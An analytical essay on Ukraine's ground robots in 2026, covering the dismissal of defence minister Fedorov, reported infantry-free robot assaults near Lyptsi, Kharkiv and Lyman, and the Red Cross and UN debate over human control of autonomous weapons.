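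Syrskyi had recommended remotely operated weapons himself, so he and Fedorov differed mainly over how far to rely on them and what to do with the infantry Ukraine still had. Ordinary brigades were getting a few dozen recruits a month while Skelia often received more than 1,000, according to the Kyiv Independent, which said Fedorov was understood to be trying to fix this. The Kyiv Independent's *Long-awaited military reform falls short as troops express continued frustration* reported that his ministry was planning in June to have foreigners make up half of the infantry and assault units, so it was not relying on robots to fill the trenches soon.

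Syrskyi thanked Fedorov, recalled the defence of Kyiv in 2022 and did not address the accusations, according to *Ousted defence minister lays bare rift at heart of Ukraine's war effort* (Hunder and Balmforth, 2026). On 20 July he denied that there had been a conflict and called the discussions normal institutional work. He had long said that protecting soldiers was his priority. Most published descriptions of his views come from his critics, so they warrant some caution.

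Procurement probably mattered more to Fedorov's dismissal than infantry did. *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), an analysis for the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies, attributes the dismissal mainly to resistance to his anti-corruption reforms. Fedorov had taken the choice of drone models away from the General Staff and tied purchases to recorded combat results, and he planned to do the same for other weapons. He told Kramer that he had raised the share of the weapons budget going to drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 per cent, and that contractors had lobbied against him. This explanation flatters Fedorov, but Taras Chmut, a Ukrainian military analyst, also thought the real fight was over procurement (Santora, 2026, *A Mandate for Change and a Monumental Test*).

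The two men also couldn't work together. Fedorov admitted he had asked Zelenskyy to replace Syrskyi, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky rejected push to fire Syrskyi as commander-in-chief, Fedorov reveals* (2026). He said Syrskyi had then blocked his initiatives and issued an ultimatum. Fedorov wanted to judge operations by digital battlefield data and give junior commanders more freedom, while Syrskyi preferred tight central control. Zelenskyy himself gave this friction as his explanation. "If the sides can't resolve an issue, I will have to resolve it," he said, according to PBS.

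Electoral politics is the hardest motive to prove. In a June poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 50 per cent of respondents trusted Fedorov, more than trusted the president. Nieczypor concludes that Zelenskyy wanted to remove a potential rival. Fedorov said he would not go into opposition during the war.

Zelenskyy first sided with Syrskyi and then dismissed him under pressure from street protests, so neither decision was a judgment on whether machines can replace infantry.

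### Under Drapatyi

Santora calls the new commander-in-chief, Drapatyi, one of the key architects of the drone line. Drapatyi publicly backed Fedorov's reforms before taking the post. He has given no interviews since, so his view of how many infantrymen robots can replace has to be inferred from his actions.

Early on, he decided to review how the army staffs its combat units and where it sends people. *Ukraine's military leadership shake-up* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by the end of October he had also cut the number of reports commanders must file and set up new commands for the Donbas front. Ukrainian forces were regaining ground in the north of the Donetsk region. Robot missions kept rising every month after the dismissals, so the supply programme evidently did not depend on Fedorov being in office.

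Ukraine's army is still short of people, and Drapatyi inherited almost no strategic reserves. In *I Have Decided That Mykhailo Drapatyi Will Become the New Commander-In-Chief* (2026), the address announcing his appointment, President Zelenskyy told him and Yevhenii Khmara, the acting defence minister, to arrange the drones and equipment that combat commanders had requested. He also asked them for "a real vision for the mobilization process".

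## Attacks without infantry, and the argument over autonomous weapons

To take a position, a robot has to cross ground the enemy is watching and then overcome soldiers in a shelter built to withstand attack. Ukrainian units have reported doing this without infantry since December 2024. Three of these attacks stand out, though nearly everything known about each comes from one side.

### Three attacks

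The Khartiia Brigade carried out the first attack without infantry in December 2024 near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Its spokesman, Sergeant Volodymyr Dehtiarov, said it involved dozens of unmanned systems. That figure includes both ground robots with machine guns and explosive FPV drones, so there may have been only a few ground robots. Operators controlled the machines remotely. *Ukraine's robotic army is bringing the fight to Russia*, an op-ed by David Kirichenko in the Kyiv Independent, calls this the first successful Ukrainian attack with only ground robots and FPV drones. But it doesn't mention prisoners or captured ground, or say whether infantry moved in afterwards, so the attack may have been a raid that damaged the Russian positions without capturing them.

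In summer 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade reported that it had taken a position and prisoners in the Kharkiv region without sending infantry. By the brigade's account, operators used FPV drones and ground robots loaded with explosives against the position, which earlier Ukrainian attacks had failed to take. One robot blew up at a dugout. When another approached, the Russians inside surrendered, and flying drones led them to Ukrainian lines. The brigade described at least two ground robots but gave no clear total.

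CNN found this story hard to corroborate. Prisoners are better evidence than a video of an explosion, but they don't prove that no infantry were nearby when they surrendered. Even if the brigade's account is entirely accurate, people had to take custody of the prisoners, and the brigade then had to hold the position.

The largest of the three attacks took place near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, in autumn 2026. Russian Telegram channels reported that the Third Army Corps had sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists them by type: two with Mk-19 automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two AT-4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight packed with explosives. In *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, written for the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, Matusiak (2026) adds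 that operators controlled the robots remotely, no infantry took part, and the target was Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division near the Chornyi Zherebets river.

The Russian channels say the attack failed because Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots, and FPV drones and drones dropping munitions stopped them, according to Kolesnikova (2026), in *"Тривожний дзвіночок"*, also for 24 Kanal. The channels had an obvious reason to exaggerate the size of an attack they claimed was defeated, so the figure of 28 may be too high. But they also called the attack an "alarm bell", which would be odd if they had invented it, and some of the fighting is on video.

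The list of weapons suggests that the attack would have been hard to finish. An AT-4 fires only once, so the 18 robots that carried them, which made up most of the force, had 36 shots in total. Eight others could be used only once, by exploding. After that, only the two grenade launchers could have kept firing, and no machine on the list could have searched a dugout. If the robots had broken through, soldiers would probably have had to follow to keep the Russians from returning.

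Still, no Ukrainian infantryman died in the attack. At the average marketplace price, 28 robots cost roughly $300,000 without weapons. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) concludes that the Russian drones won but that it won't matter much, because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. An army can repeat a failed robot attack more easily than a failed infantry attack. But FPV drones are much cheaper than ground robots, so Russia can afford to repeat its defence too.

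Smaller attacks have gone better. Matusiak reports that the 100th Mechanised Brigade carried out a successful attack in May 2026 with three robots, one of which drew the Russians' attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter.

In September and October the Third Army Corps also retook more than 176 square kilometres around Lyman in an operation called Vivaldi. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps' strike-robot unit, said robots did up to 80 per cent of the supply work and 90 per cent of the evacuations. According to Matusiak's article, they in effect replaced about 6,000 infantrymen. That number is hard to check, and the percentages refer to transport. Soldiers clearly took part in the advance, since the article also mentions reducing losses among the advancing units.

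### Zelenskyy's claim and Fedorov's goal

In April 2026 Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position with unmanned systems alone. He probably meant the 3rd Assault Brigade's operation in summer 2025, the best-known case of Russians giving up a position to robots. In a commentary published that April, RAND treated the capture as news and called it a milestone, but did not name the unit, place or date. If Zelenskyy meant the 2025 operation, he was repeating a claim that was most of a year old and that CNN had trouble confirming.

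Fedorov was defence minister in April, but when he launched his private Army of Robots in September, he set a goal of capturing a Russian position without infantry within the next 12 months. This seems at first to contradict Zelenskyy's claim that the army had already done so.

The most likely explanation is that Fedorov wants a more automated attack than the earlier ones. According to YAC News, he wants robots and drones to take the position while working together "under shared algorithms". People steered the machines in the earlier attacks. Under shared algorithms, software would coordinate at least some of what the machines do, which no one has reported in any of the three attacks. Fedorov may also have thought of the earlier capture as a one-off that the army couldn't yet repeat. Both explanations are compatible with what Zelenskyy said, but they make his milestone less significant than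 it sounded.

### Humanoid robots

Fedorov's other deadline is for a humanoid robot, but accounts differ on what the robot must do. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* cites a Ukrainian report that he wants one to kill a Russian soldier within six months. *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) describes the goal as a "confirmed battlefield result", which could be much less than a kill.

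The promotional video shows humanoids evacuating the wounded, clearing mines and entering dangerous areas, as Vorobiova described. Fedorov has much simpler jobs in mind for them first: reloading a machine gun, replacing a battery, installing a sensor. A humanoid that could reload an armed robot on the spot would shorten absences like those of the robot that guarded an intersection in 2025, though the humanoid would need charging too.

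Around the start of October, Fedorov told Forbes Ukraine that he expected a first prototype within a month. He estimated the price at $40,000 to $70,000, falling to $10,000 to $20,000 in mass production, according to Esina's (2026) article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *На Украине собрались строить роботов для замены пехоты*. The headline says that Ukraine plans to build robots to replace infantry, while the text refers to replacing a soldier in certain tasks. Even the mass-production price is about what Ukraine already pays for a wheeled or tracked supply robot. Parakilas also points out that wheels and tracks are mechanically simpler than legs and a low vehicle is harder to see. For now, it is hard to name a front-line job, other than one that needs hands, for which a humanoid would be the better purchase.

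### Why support work suits robots better

RAND argues that, for the foreseeable future, ground robots will be more useful supporting infantry than replacing them. One reason is that infantry can climb, jump or wade past obstacles that stop wheeled or tracked vehicles, and many enemy strongpoints have no road leading to them. A supply crew can look for a route its robot can manage, but an attacker has to go where the enemy is, and the enemy will have chosen that place partly because it is hard to reach.

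Another difficulty is the link between the robot and its operator. Jamming, bad weather and hills can interrupt a radio signal. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it limits how far the robot can go, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it.

A robot that drove itself would need the link less. But finding a way across a battlefield takes a lot of computing power, which RAND says could be placed on the robot or elsewhere. Onboard computers make the robot more expensive and complicated, which matters when Russian drones destroy so many. Computers elsewhere have to send the robot instructions over the vulnerable link.

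These problems affect supply robots too, but a failure is usually less serious for them. A supply robot that loses its signal at night on a track several kilometres behind the trench may survive until the link returns, while a robot that stops in view of a Russian machine gun probably won't.

RAND's argument is slightly dated, because Tencore's AI-driven trip in December makes self-driving look closer than it did in April. But a robot that can follow a route may not be able to work out what to do when it reaches an occupied trench, and the reported failure near Lyman fits RAND's view that attacking is much harder.

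### What the machine does and what the operator does

Weak radio links create pressure to make ground robots more autonomous. Matusiak concluded from Lyman that such attacks need fibre-optic control or some AI, because hills and vegetation make radio contact harder for ground robots than for flying drones.

Autonomy can mean different things, however. Nearly every Ukrainian ground robot still has a human driver. But the Third Army Corps has developed a tactic called Griffin, in which heavy drones carry ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. Matusiak writes that the robots then move autonomously towards their assigned objectives. If so, the software chooses the route to a destination that people have already set.

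Software also helps operators find targets, for example by highlighting enemy positions it has identified, according to RAND. On some flying drones, the operator picks a target and software steers the final approach, so jamming near the target no longer protects it. On armed ground robots, the operator normally aims and fires, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away, according to a photo caption in Mukhina's *War's next tech leap* (2026).

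Machines that choose their own targets are still rare. Fedorov expects them to come, and he has said that Ukraine tested one in Russian-occupied Crimea. A single test doesn't show how reliably that drone could tell a soldier from a civilian, or a fighting soldier from one trying to surrender. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, but not on a large scale (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

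"Robots instead of people" can refer to two changes. Remote control moves soldiers away from the front, but a person still decides whom to shoot. Autonomous targeting removes that human decision, but it may not move anyone out of danger, because the operator was already in a dugout or a command centre. Ukraine has made a lot of progress with remote control and has only begun to test autonomous targeting.

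### Saving soldiers' lives as an argument for autonomy

Fedorov's new project treats replacing soldiers and making weapons autonomous as the same goal. "The answer is not more people on the front lines, but full autonomy," its website says, according to The Jerusalem Post. This leaves out remote control, which accounts for most of the lives Ukrainian robots save now.

A better argument for autonomy is that it can save soldiers' lives. Robots go where soldiers would otherwise have to go, but Russia can jam the link to a robot. If the robot can't then finish the job on its own, soldiers have to do it.

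This argument is convincing for supply and evacuation, and it raises few questions about killing there, because a robot can drive itself home after losing its signal without being allowed to shoot anyone. For weapons, it supports autonomous targeting only where other remedies have failed. Crews can use several radio networks at once, lay a cable, or let software finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. In some cases none of these will work, and a machine that picks its own targets would keep infantry out of an assault. Much of the argument depends on how common those cases are, and nobody has published figures on that.

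Autonomy could also save labour. If each of the 28 robots near Lyman needed its own driver, the attack took about as many people as an infantry platoon, not counting those who flew drones or prepared the machines. If software let one person supervise four robots, seven people would be enough. This is a good reason for Fedorov's shared algorithms, but the 21 drivers they would free were not at the front.

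Fedorov also has a business interest, because he is now asking for investment in the technology he says will save soldiers. His network of defence firms is linked to a company he is founding with backing from Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software firm Palantir, according to YAC News. That doesn't make him wrong, and he was promoting ground robots years before he had a company.

### The Red Cross position

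The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, is concerned with the decision to use force. It doesn't object to a robot carrying water or a wounded man. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. That person doesn't know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when and where.

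In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and on its use near civilians, along with supervision by a person who can step in. It campaigned for binding rules throughout 2026. In June, ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to start negotiating a new protocol in November. During the November talks, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

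Most of what Ukraine's robots do falls outside these proposals. An operator who watches a tree line through a camera and fires a machine gun remotely is still making the decision. The ICRC's limits would apply to the drone in Crimea if it was selecting among vehicles, and the ICRC would want it banned if it was selecting among people. Fedorov's plan for taking a position without infantry could fall inside or outside the proposals, depending on whether a person has to approve each target. Even if approval is required, someone who approves targets for many robots within a few seconds may have little real control.

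The laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered. By the brigade's account, the Russians who surrendered in summer 2025 did so as a robot full of explosives came towards them, and an operator could see this and hold off. An autonomous robot would have had to recognise the surrender by itself. The argument that robots save soldiers' lives has little bearing on this problem, because the lives in question are Ukrainian.

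Governments that oppose a treaty reply that the existing laws of war are sufficient. The United States would largely leave each state to apply its own controls in line with those laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. These governments have a point, since existing law forbids attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But it doesn't settle how much a commander must know about a target before launching a weapon that will choose it later, and states that want to save their soldiers will be tempted to require very little.

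A treaty could also put Ukraine at a practical disadvantage. Russia could refuse to join or break it, and Ukraine would then be alone in obeying the rules in a war where it has fewer soldiers. Even so, the Guardian listed Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

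### The UN talks in November 2026

States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva from 16 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. A proposal with wider support set 2028 as the deadline.

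*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened. Delegates began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

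Løvold, whose group Lex International wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberately stalling. They thought the American delegates, by contrast, were looking for a text that everyone could accept, though the United States remained reluctant to accept binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026.

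The new mandate gives states until 2028. Three days after the talks ended, the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). Fedorov's deadline for capturing a position using shared algorithms is September 2027, so Ukraine may attempt it before states agree on any new rule.
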